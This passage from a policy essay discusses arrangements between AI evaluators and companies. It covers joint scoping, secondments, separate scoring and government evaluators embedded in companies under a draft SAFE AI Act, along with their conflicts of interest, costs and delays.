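| Secondment | A member of staff, for a fixed period | Tests of the secondee's own employer | Divided loyalty, or leaked test tasks |
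| Shared design, separate scoring | The threat model, sample tasks and scoring rules | The final tasks and the scoring | The company trains its model on similar tasks |
| Government evaluators inside companies | The company's workplace and models | The evaluators' employer, the safety standards and the power to block a release | Evaluators adopt the company's assumptions, or give in to political pressure |

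Joint scoping takes little effort and should be the least risky way for evaluators and decision-makers to work together. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that evaluations need a clear framework for what companies should do with the results. A scoping meeting is a good time to ask for one. But a company may steer the meeting towards questions it expects to do well on. For example, it might agree to a test of whether the model can attack a network alone but decline a test of whether the model helps a beginner do so. Evaluators can limit this by keeping the right to add questions and by publishing a list of what the company declined to have tested.

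A secondment might place a ministry official with an evaluation team, or a company's safety engineer at AISI, for six months. Secondees can learn things that nobody would think to write in a report, such as which meeting really settles a launch date. But the engineer could take knowledge of AISI's secret test tasks back to the company, and an evaluator on loan to a company may hope for a job there. Neither should work on tests that affect the other organization, even though this limits what they can learn.

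When evaluators and decision-makers design a test together, it should still be scored separately, because small judgments can change the result. The invented company's model solved 33 of 60 tasks, and it needed 36 to reach the threshold. If three attempts were borderline, whoever marked them decided whether the company had to add safeguards. The markers should therefore work for someone other than the company, and ideally they shouldn't know the threshold or which model they are marking. The final tasks may also have to stay secret from the developer. Manheim accepts secrecy for tests used in audits, but notes that it also makes them harder for the public and policymakers to examine. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing the tasks after they stop using them.

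The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, which would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among the bill's three sponsors, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

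Unlike outsiders, evaluators inside a company could test the version it was about to launch, rather than one that engineers were still changing, and could hear about a decision early enough for a result to affect it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a similar arrangement, giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, which a legal right of access would prevent.

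The evaluators could still come to see things as the company does after working alongside its engineers for a year. The government could move them to another company every year or so, and have a second team that had never worked there score a sample of their tests. It could also let the evaluators publish their disagreements with the Commerce Secretary. The bill would let the Secretary block a release, and a political appointee might have reasons to favour or punish a particular company. The dispute over Fable 5 would have been easier to judge if the public had known what the government's evaluators thought on the day of the order.

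Cost is another difficulty, though the small number of companies helps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, which assumes that new private firms would do the assessments. It suggests that with only about five leading developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. But that proposal would let a company release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having the capacity to finish in time. CAISI's entire current budget would provide $2 million a year for each of five companies, leaving nothing for research or for testing anyone else's models.

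The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. Some of the delay may be hard to avoid, since the government would have to hire and train people who could earn far more at the companies they were testing. Companies and evaluators could try joint scoping and separate scoring in the meantime, since neither requires a law.
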